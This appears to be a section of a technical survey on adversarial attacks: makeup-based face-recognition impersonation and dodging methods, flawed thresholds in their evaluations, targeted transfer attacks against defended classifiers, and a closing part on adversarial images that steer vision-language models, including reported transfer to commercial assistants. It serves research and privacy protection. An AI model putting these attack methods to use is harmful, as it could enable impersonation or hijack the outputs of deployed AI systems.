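Makeup attacks have become much better at making unseen face recognition models match a photo to a chosen person, but the most successful attacks change the photo more than a budget of 16/255 would allow, and the one that changes it least barely transfers. All of them hide the adversarial change in cosmetics such as eye shadow or lipstick, so it can be visible as long as it looks like makeup.

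Much of this work aims to protect people from unwanted face recognition. *Protecting Facial Privacy* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shares Merrigan and Smeaton's aim of letting people protect their photos before posting them. Here the "attacker" is the photo's owner, and the victim model is the unwanted recogniser.

### Impersonation as a targeted attack

A face recogniser f turns each photo into a list of numbers. It decides that two photos show the same person if the cosine similarity of their lists exceeds a threshold τ. An altered photo x′ impersonates the person in photo z if

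cos(f(x′), f(z)) > τ

*Adv-Makeup* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) set τ so that each recogniser would wrongly match 1% of pairs of different people. The values of τ were 0.167 for IR152, 0.241 for IRSE50, 0.302 for MobileFace and 0.409 for FaceNet.

The untargeted version is called dodging, and it succeeds if the altered photo no longer matches other photos of its owner. A face recognition model can match the altered photo to both the target and the owner, so a targeted success isn't always an untargeted one, as it would be with an ordinary classifier. For example, IRSE50 would match the photo to both people if its similarity were 0.30 to the target and 0.50 to the owner's other photos. Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar (2023) point out in *CLIP2Protect* that privacy calls for dodging, although most earlier makeup attacks aimed at impersonation.

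### Two attacks with a GAN discriminator

Adv-Makeup's generator adds eye shadow to an image of the area around the eyes. The target person's image is used only in the loss, 1 − cos(f(z), f(x′)), so each generator is trained for one target. For realism, a discriminator compares the output with real eye makeup. Unlike AdvGAN's, it allows visible changes that look like makeup. Three more losses smooth the edge of the eye shadow and blend it with the rest of the face.

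To improve transfer, Yin and colleagues use meta-learning with three surrogates. The generator takes a trial step against one surrogate, and the result is tested on another that was held back. Both losses then guide the real update, which favours changes that work on more than one model. Meta-learning raised success by only 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points over ordinary training on all three surrogates.

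AMT-GAN, the attack by Hu and colleagues, takes a photo x of the face to protect and a photo y of a reference face wearing the desired makeup. The target is again fixed during training. One discriminator tests whether the result looks like a real made-up face, and another tests the reverse operation, which removes makeup. A colour loss compares the lips, eye shadow and skin with the reference. To improve transfer, the attack randomly resizes the image or adds noise before computing the attack loss, which averages 1 − cos over three surrogates.

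Makeup generators usually also learn from a cycle loss, which checks that removing the new makeup restores the original photo:

‖G(G(x, y), x) − x‖₁

This conflicts with the attack, because the first output is adversarial and can confuse the generator when it comes back as an input. Hu and colleagues therefore train another network, H, to clean each output before the next step:

‖H(G(H(G(x, y)), x)) − x‖₁

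Without H, FID rose from 34.4 to 37.5, but PSNR fell by only 0.2 dB. There was no similar comparison for the discriminators, so their contribution remains unclear.

### A search inside StyleGAN

CLIP2Protect starts from StyleGAN2, a GAN that already generates realistic faces. It finds a latent code w that reproduces the user's photo and fine-tunes the GAN until the copy is nearly perfect. It then changes w over 50 gradient steps to minimise

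L = L_adv + 0.5 · L_clip + 0.01 · L_latent

L_adv = cos(f(G(w)), f(x)) − cos(f(G(w)), f(z))

L_adv moves the face towards the target and away from its owner, so it works for both impersonation and dodging. Averaging it over several surrogates helps transfer. The makeup comes from a text prompt such as "red lipstick". L_clip is small when the photo's CLIP features change in the same direction as the text's features do from "face" to the prompt. L_latent keeps w near its starting value. The search leaves StyleGAN's early layers unchanged because they control face shape, and changing them can make the photo look like someone else.

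Realism comes from the pretrained GAN and from staying close to the original code, since the search uses no discriminator. The search needs no retraining for a new target, but Shamshad and colleagues report that it takes about 70 seconds for each large photo. AMT-GAN takes less than a second per photo, after about 13 hours of training for each target. For a single target, the search is therefore faster overall for up to about 670 photos, which would cover many people's needs.

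### A diffusion successor

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffAM*, return to a reference photo because text describes makeup only roughly. (A different Sun led the work on GAKer.) They first fine-tune a diffusion model to remove the makeup from the reference y, which gives a bare face ŷ. The difference between the two in CLIP's features, E(y) − E(ŷ), represents putting on that makeup. A second diffusion model then learns to change the user's photo in the same direction:

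L_dir = 1 − cos( E(x′) − E(x), E(y) − E(ŷ) )

A colour loss controls the strength of the makeup, and an attack loss averaged over three surrogate models is meant to improve target success and transfer. LPIPS and a pixel loss preserve the rest of the photo. Only a short part of the diffusion process is run, because a longer run changes facial features. Lengthening the run from 60 to 200 steps raised FID from 26.1 to 47.3.

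### Success and image quality together

Sun and colleagues compare all four attacks on 1,000 photos from CelebA-HQ and 332 from LADN, two collections of faces, with four target people. Each recogniser serves in turn as the victim, with the other three as surrogates. The first column averages all four victims and both collections, and the second covers FaceNet on CelebA-HQ:

| Attack | Average success | Success on FaceNet | FID | PSNR | SSIM |
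|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 1.1% | – | – | – |
| Adv-Makeup | 14.7% | 1.4% | 4.2 | 34.5 | 0.985 |
| AMT-GAN | 52.8% | 16.6% | 34.4 | 19.5 | 0.787 |
| CLIP2Protect | 64.9% | 41.7% | 37.1 | 19.4 | 0.603 |
| DiffAM | 77.9% | 64.7% | 26.1 | 20.5 | 0.886 |

Adv-Makeup changes the face least and transfers worst. On FaceNet, it does hardly better than the unaltered photo. Among the other three methods, DiffAM has both the highest success and the best image quality, so they don't show the same trade-off.

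Adv-Makeup can alter only the area around the eyes, which probably limits its success more than the size of the change does. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a noise attack called TIP-IM had a PSNR of 33.2 dB, close to Adv-Makeup's, yet averaged 50.1% success on the same photos.

Adv-Makeup also did much better in its own tests than in those by Hu and colleagues. With LADN photos, Yin and colleagues report a 33.2% success rate on FaceNet, while Hu and colleagues measured 1.0%. The two tests used different targets. Hu and colleagues also scored the attack against a photo of the target person that was not used in the loss, whereas Yin and colleagues seem to have used the same photo for both.

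It is less certain that each new attack improved on the last. The success rates for the three older attacks match those in earlier papers to two decimals, so Sun and colleagues probably copied them. But Sun and colleagues give CLIP2Protect an FID of 37.1 and an SSIM of 0.603, while its designers report 26.6 and 0.75. By the designers' figures, CLIP2Protect has a better FID than AMT-GAN and almost the same FID as DiffAM.

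The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from changing one setting within CLIP2Protect. A larger weight on L_latent keeps the face closer to the original:

| Weight on L_latent | FID | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.6 | 31.2% |
| 0.1 | 21.4 | 39.0% |
| 0.05 | 25.2 | 57.4% |
| 0.01 | 27.8 | 76.2% |
| 0.005 | 30.1 | 83.8% |
| 0 | 43.2 | 93.6% |

Every gain in success came with a worse FID. A better method can improve both, as DiffAM seems to, but its users probably still have to trade one against the other.

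*Adv-TGD* (2026), which describes a text-guided diffusion attack, reports strong transfer with a PSNR of 28.2 dB and an SSIM of 0.981. Both scores are well above DiffAM's, although two other diffusion attacks in its comparison have a better FID.

### How much of the change is just makeup?

Makeup itself lowers PSNR and SSIM, even if the user wanted it. Hu and colleagues also measured PSGAN, an ordinary makeup generator whose design they followed for AMT-GAN. Without any attack, its images had a PSNR of 18.1 dB, an SSIM of 0.804 and an FID of 27.7. AMT-GAN's low PSNR therefore comes mostly from the makeup, while the attack may explain its higher FID of 34.4. Hu and colleagues conclude that the usual metrics don't suit makeup and that the field needs new ones.

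The choice of makeup has little effect on success. CLIP2Protect's success ranged from 74.1% to 79.2% across five text prompts, and DiffAM's from 76.0% to 79.1% across five reference photos. This suggests the recognisers respond mainly to adversarial details within the makeup.

### Impersonation within a budget of 16/255

Yang and colleagues adapted C-GSP, their multi-target generator, to faces without using makeup. It minimises the squared distance between the altered photo's features and the target's:

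‖f(x + G(x, c)) − f(z_c)‖²

Here z_c is a photo of target person c. They used ArcFace as the only surrogate and kept every colour change within 16/255. With one target and 1,000 source photos, the impersonation rates were:

| Victim | MIM | DIM | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 34.4% | 38.8% | 65.2% |
| CosFace | 16.6% | 21.2% | 56.2% |
| SphereFace | 22.4% | 27.4% | 52.2% |
| MobileFace | 35.0% | 44.3% | 83.5% |

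With five targets, the generator still reached 47.9% to 67.8%, compared with 16.4% to 36.1% for DIM. Its advantage therefore extends beyond object classifiers, though both gradient attacks ran for far fewer than 300 steps.

Attacks can transfer without visible makeup. The perturbation budget guarantees a PSNR of at least 24 dB, while AMT-GAN, CLIP2Protect and DiffAM score 19 to 21 dB. At 19.5 dB, pixel values typically change by 27 out of 255. But smaller changes don't always look more natural. For example, TIP-IM, which adds noise, has a PSNR almost 14 dB higher than AMT-GAN's but a worse FID, at 38.7.

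Yang and colleagues report no quality scores for their faces. They also used different photos, targets and thresholds from the makeup studies, so the similar success rates on FaceNet, 65.2% for their noise and 64.7% for DiffAM, don't show that noise works as well as DiffAM.

### Copied thresholds and incompatible tests

Even the four makeup attacks may not have been tested in quite the same way. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined the evaluations of thirteen face-privacy methods. The code for AMT-GAN and CLIP2Protect crops the photo to a box around the face, while DiffAM's feeds the whole photo to the recogniser. Real systems usually also rotate and scale the face so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions.

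Ten of the thirteen methods nevertheless use the four thresholds from *Adv-Makeup*. With aligned faces, these thresholds give a false match rate of about 1%, as intended. With whole photos, the rate is 2.3% to 5.4%. A threshold that is too low makes impersonation look easier and dodging look harder. When Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected the threshold, two published impersonation results fell by more than half.

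The unaltered photos in the makeup tests fit this explanation. They matched the target 4.6% of the time on average, and 12.7% for MobileFace on CelebA-HQ, instead of the nominal 1%. The four targets may also happen to resemble many people. Part of DiffAM's lead could come from its different input. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that two papers' results for the same method, photos and thresholds differed by up to 23.7 points on one recogniser.

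Passing a threshold is also easier than being the best match. On CelebA-HQ, CLIP2Protect averaged 61.6% success in the threshold test. In a separate test, where the recogniser searched a gallery that also contained another photo of the owner, the target came first for only 18.2% of photos. Dodging worked much better in that test, with the owner failing to come first for 77.7% of photos.

### Later recognisers and real viewers

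A posted photo stays the same, but the company that scrapes it can switch to a newer recogniser. DiffAM's 2024 evaluation still used the same four public recognisers as *Adv-Makeup* in 2021, so it provides little evidence about later ones. Sun and colleagues provide a partial check with commercial services, reporting average similarity scores for DiffAM of about 70 out of 100 on Face++ and 50 on Aliyun. These averages don't show how many photos would pass as the target.

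Parlayıcı and colleagues tested three newer recognisers, but the results they highlight concern noise attacks and dodging. Switching from whole photos to aligned faces reduced the momentum attack's protection by 56% on the usual four recognisers and by 90% to 98% on the newer ones. Including the alignment step when optimising the noise restored much of that protection. Makeup might lose less protection from alignment because it covers broad areas, but that needs testing.

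The altered appearance may also put users off. Hu and colleagues admit that AMT-GAN works and looks better on women's photos, because its training data contains more of them. In *Flux-Guard*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that some makeup styles attract attention, and instead build the attack into edits the user requested. *MASQUE* confines the makeup to chosen parts of the face.

Comparisons of these attacks rely mainly on quality scores and example pictures, which can't show whether people would post the results. In a useful user study, participants would judge altered photos of themselves, since a face can look natural without looking like the person in the photo.

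Real makeup can also work, at least for dodging. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), a makeup artist copied digital designs onto participants' faces. The system recognised the participants in 47.6% of video frames without makeup, 33.7% with random makeup and 1.2% with the adversarial design. For impersonation, Yin and colleagues had 20 people wear Adv-Makeup's eye shadow as a temporary tattoo, which worked better than adversarial glasses and hats on two commercial services.

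## Do these attacks work against defended models and newer kinds of model?

Targeted attacks rarely succeed against strong defences at the usual perturbation limit of 16/255. M3D, the best generator in the 2026 benchmark, averaged 61.9% target success on undefended models but only 0.2% against an adversarially trained classifier, where random guessing would give 0.1%. Weaker defences are much less effective, and studies have reported high success rates against models that answer in text, even commercial ones.

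### How the defences work

Adversarial training makes the classifier itself harder to fool, and how much harder depends partly on the attack used to make the training images. The one-step attack is the fastest. Mądry and colleagues used PGD, which finds more harmful changes but takes several times as long. Ensemble adversarial training, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, mixes ordinary photos with one-step adversarial images, some from the network being trained and some from two other networks that have had no adversarial training.

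Purification leaves the classifier alone and cleans the image first. If P is the purifier, the label becomes C(P(x′)) instead of C(x′). DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, starts by burying the perturbation in random noise z:

x_noisy = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · z

The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, which should leave a clean photo. Diffusion models usually store colours on a scale from −1 to 1, where a budget of 16/255 allows changes of about 0.125. If a is 0.9, the perturbation shrinks to 0.12 at most, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Noise this strong hides fine-grained changes, but a broad pattern is more likely to survive because the noise averages out over a large area. Adding more noise would remove more of the attack, but also more of the photo.

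### Why an attack unaware of the defence is a weak test

An attacker who doesn't know about a purifier P minimises J(f(x′), t), but the defender runs f(P(x′)), so the attack may fail only because it was optimised against the wrong model. An attacker who knows about P can minimise J(f(P(x′)), t) and so look for changes that survive the cleaning. Xiao and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have defeated most defences that process the input, but they tested AdvGAN under what they call a "weaker threat model", in which the attacker is unaware of any defence.

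Most of the results below share this weakness, because a transfer attack builds its images using a different model from the one it targets. These results estimate the risk from an outside attacker, but a low success rate doesn't show that the defended model is safe.

### AdvGAN's results from 2018

Xiao and colleagues trained generators on ordinary classifiers and tested the images on adversarially trained versions of the same networks. The table gives some of the success rates:

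| Classifier | Adversarial training | One-step attack | Optimisation attack | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST model B | PGD | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| MNIST model C | PGD | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 | One-step | 13.1% | 11.9% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 | PGD | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet-34 | One-step | 5.0% | 7.6% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet-34 | PGD | 14.9% | 13.9% | 20.8% |

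AdvGAN had the highest success rate in every combination of classifier and defence except model B with PGD training, 14 of the 15 in total. But its success rates were far below the 94.7% to 99.3% it achieved on the undefended classifiers.

The CIFAR-10 results are odd because all three attacks did best against PGD training, which should be the strongest defence. Ordinary errors may explain this. Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network, trained with PGD, mislabelled about 13% of unaltered photos, which is close to the 13.9% and 14.9% in the last row. If any wrong label counted as a success, many of the successes in the table may have nothing to do with the attacks. Xiao and colleagues don't say which errors they counted or how the defended networks did on unaltered photos.

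The black-box version of AdvGAN, which builds a copy of the model it attacks by querying it, also had a smaller lead over other attacks on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Against defended MNIST classifiers, it succeeded on 10.3% to 12.2% of images, compared with 2.4% to 3.5% for the other attacks. On CIFAR-10, it beat the one-step attack by only 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points.

AdvGAN's best-known result comes from a public challenge that Mądry's group set up with a robust MNIST classifier. The abstract says that AdvGAN came "first with 92.76% accuracy", which is easy to misread as a success rate. It is the share of images that the classifier still labelled correctly, so a lower figure is better for the attacker:

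| Attack on the challenge model | Accuracy left | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 93.66% | 6.34% |
| Optimisation attack | 91.69% | 8.31% |
| AdvGAN, trained on the model itself | 88.93% | 11.07% |
| AdvGAN, black-box | 92.76% | 7.24% |

With access to the model, AdvGAN caused an error on roughly one image in nine. Any wrong digit counted, so the targeted rate may be lower. AdvGAN's lead over PGD also depended on the strength of the PGD attack. When Tsai used the same challenge later in 2018, the best PGD attack on its list had reached an error rate of 10.38%.

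### Why C-GSP gets through and M3D doesn't

Yang and colleagues report that C-GSP reached its target on 32% to 40% of images against three adversarially trained networks. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, M3D, also a generator built for transfer, reached its target on 0.2% of images against another adversarially trained network. The networks C-GSP attacked used ensemble adversarial training, which seems to be a much weaker defence than the one M3D faced.

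Here are Yang and colleagues' results with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The last three columns are defended models, and "ens3" and "ens4" are two versions of the same defence:

| Attack | Inception v4, undefended | Inception v3 ens3 | Inception v3 ens4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit attack | 5.6% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| CDA | 57.6% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| CDA, smoothed after training | 31.3% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
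| C-GSP | 66.9% | 39.7% | 37.2% | 32.2% |

CDA nearly matches C-GSP on the undefended model but fails on the defended ones. Yang and colleagues built smoothing into C-GSP's training specifically to help against adversarially trained models. This forces its generator to find patterns that still work after blurring. Blurring CDA's finished perturbations helps a little against the defended models, but it cuts CDA's success on Inception v4 by nearly half.

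The defence therefore blocks one kind of perturbation but not another. This makes sense if the networks learned to ignore the fine noise of one-step attacks but were not trained to resist broad patterns that resemble the target class. The shared Inception design may also help C-GSP, but only slightly, since C-GSP still reached 29.9% to 32.0% with ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

The benchmark's adversarially trained model comes from *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020). That method also uses one-step images, so the number of steps can't explain the difference. But it starts each attack from a random point within the budget and always attacks the current network, whereas ensemble training takes some of its images from networks that stay fixed as the classifier learns. Classifiers trained with the Wong method also resist PGD. Wang and colleagues don't state the budget used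 to train their model, and they didn't test C-GSP, so this explanation is inferred from comparing the defences, not tested directly.

The benchmark's other defences also differ greatly in strength. HGD and NRP are purifiers that use trained networks to remove adversarial noise. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, which gives a provable guarantee against small changes. All the attacks in the table are targeted:

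| Defence | M3D | TTP | L2T | Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 80.2% | 57.8% | 86.8% | 56.3% |
| NRP | 3.5% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| DiffPure | 1.7% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

HGD hardly works as a defence here, since M3D does better against it than against most undefended models in the benchmark. Targeted attacks could appear to defeat defences in general if a study tested only HGD and ensemble-trained networks, and would appear never to defeat them if it tested only the last two rows.

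### What a larger budget does

Naseer and colleagues provide the most controlled evidence on both the strength of the defence and the size of the change. They trained TTP on four ordinary ResNets and attacked several versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Four versions had gone through adversarial training with PGD, within either an L∞ or an L2 limit:

| Limit used to train the victim | Success at 16/255 | Success at 32/255 |
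|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.5 | 14.23% | 70.22% |
| L∞, 1 | 1.24% | 34.21% |
| L2, 0.1 | 74.95% | 90.42% |
| L2, 0.5 | 7.62% | 58.25% |

Doubling the attack budget from 16/255 to 32/255 raised success from 14.23% to 70.22% on the first defended model and from 1.24% to 34.21% on the second, although changes of 32/255 are usually visible. The increase is much larger than on an undefended classifier, where success is already high at 16/255.

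The training limits in the first two rows are presumably in units of 1/255, like the attack budgets, so the first model was trained only on changes of up to half a colour step. Even so, it stopped most attacks that changed the image by up to 32 times as much. Doubling the training limit to 1 cut the remaining success rate at 16/255 by more than 90%. M3D's 0.2% in the benchmark isn't surprising, because defenders often train ImageNet models with even larger limits of 2/255 or 4/255.

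Extra surrogates also helped. A TTP generator trained on ResNet-50 alone reached only 4.63% on the first model at 16/255 and 46.82% at 32/255. All these attacks had an advantage because the victim shared its architecture with a surrogate.

Other kinds of robust training offered less protection. The same four-surrogate generator succeeded on 88.79% of images against a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, a method that distorts photos to prepare a network for everyday damage such as blur. It succeeded on 57.75% against a network trained only on artistically repainted photos.

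Naseer and colleagues also placed purifiers and filters in front of two ordinary classifiers. JPEG compression protected them least. NRP protected them best at a perturbation budget of 16/255, but its protection weakened quickly as the budget grew, and at 32/255 a simple median blur did better. However, the blur greatly reduces accuracy on clean photos.

### An anomaly in the benchmark

The results for OPS in the 2026 benchmark seem to contradict all this. OPS, which the benchmark lists as a targeted attack, has success rates of 45.2% against adversarial training, 36.3% against randomised smoothing, 48.8% against NRP and 39.1% against DiffPure. The other eight attacks in the table stay below 3% against all four defences.

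Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, designed OPS to imitate an attack on many models at once. At each step, it adds random noise to the image, applies random transformations and averages the gradients over all the combinations. With T steps, Nₑ noise samples and Nₚ transformations, it needs

T · (Nₑ · Nₚ + 1) gradients

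The largest OPS setting, with 10 steps and 30 samples of each kind, requires 9,010 gradients per image. This extra computation might make OPS stronger than its rivals, but it can't explain why its targeted version would do better against adversarial training (45.2%) than against an undefended VGG-16 (19.7%) or vision transformer (13.0%).

The figures for defended models are probably misclassification rates. OPS, as Guo and colleagues published it, is untargeted and only pushes the image away from its correct label, so the benchmark must have adapted it. Wang and colleagues' only formula for success also counts any wrong label. By that measure, even weak attacks score about 40% against the adversarially trained model. The plain untargeted iterated attack scores 39.7% against it, but misleads the undefended vision transformer on only 7.5% of images. The defended model apparently mislabels more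 than a third of the photos without any attack, so a rate of 45.2% would be unremarkable.

The benchmark's text supports this reading. Wang and colleagues write that all the targeted attacks in this table have limited effectiveness against defences, which wouldn't be true if the OPS row were right. The error, if it is one, also inflates OPS's overall average, which is 37.7% as printed but 23.7% on the seven undefended models that didn't serve as the surrogate.

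The untargeted version of OPS made classifiers err on 88.9% of images protected by DiffPure, compared with 8.7% for the plain iterated attack. DiffPure therefore fails to protect the correct label against a strong transfer attack, although it stops nearly every attempt to make a classifier output a label chosen by the attacker.

### What is the target when a model answers in text?

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. It has no fixed list of classes, so the condition C(x′) = t no longer applies. An attacker could try to force an exact sentence, but most transfer attacks try to make the answer convey a chosen meaning. The attacker picks a target picture z, such as an airplane on a runway, and tries to make the model describe the altered dog photo as if it showed that scene.

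The usual method works on an image encoder E, such as CLIP's. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that maximises

cos(E(x + δ), E(z))

*AnyAttack* (2025) trains a generator for this purpose that receives only the encoded target, so δ = G(E(z)). The attack then adds δ to an unrelated photo. Training uses LAION-400M, about 400 million captioned web pictures, and needs no labels because any picture can serve as the target. GAKer and CD-MTA were also designed to let any picture serve as the target, but they attacked classifiers and used much less training data. *AnyAttack* reports success on open models such as BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, and transfer to commercial systems from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

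Gradient-based attacks are competitive here too. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which matches random crops of the photo to the target picture, and reported success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In the human test described earlier, people found M-Attack's images less suspicious than AnyAttack's.

These percentages aren't comparable with target success rates on ImageNet. Suppose the model describes the altered photo as "a dog in front of an airplane". A test that looks for the keyword "airplane" would count this as a success, but one that requires the dog to disappear would not. If another language model rates the similarity, the result could be either, depending on the threshold, as in face recognition.

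Transfer to unseen models may also be easier than it sounds. In their review of attacks beyond image classification, Wang and colleagues attribute transfer between vision-language models to the similar way they arrange images and text after contrastive training, the method behind CLIP. Many open models reuse CLIP's encoder or a close relative, so an attacker with CLIP may already have part of the target model. Wang and colleagues add that attacks often transfer poorly when they ignore the interaction between image and text. VLATTACK instead searches for changes to both.

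### Have generators helped to train robust models?

Xiao and colleagues suggested in 2018 that AdvGAN could speed up adversarial training because it generates adversarial images so quickly, but they didn't test this. However, adversarial training needs images that fool the current network, and a fixed generator targets only the weaknesses of the network it was trained against. The classifier could learn to ignore that generator's patterns and remain vulnerable to other attacks. Retraining the generator along with the classifier would avoid this, but would use up much of the time saved.

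*Rob-GAN* (2019) uses its generator to make new training pictures, as in an ordinary GAN, and a gradient-based attacker to perturb real ones. The discriminator, which is also the classifier, learns from both. *Rob-GAN* reports a more robust classifier than adversarial training alone produced, as well as faster GAN training and better generated pictures.

The largest later gains also came from generating ordinary pictures and then running gradient-based adversarial training on them. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used a diffusion model to create a large supply of labelled pictures. Its best network kept 70.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Mądry and colleagues' network had kept 46% in 2017 at the same budget, though against a different attack. In 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via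 Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* raised the AutoAttack figure to about 74%, again with generated pictures.
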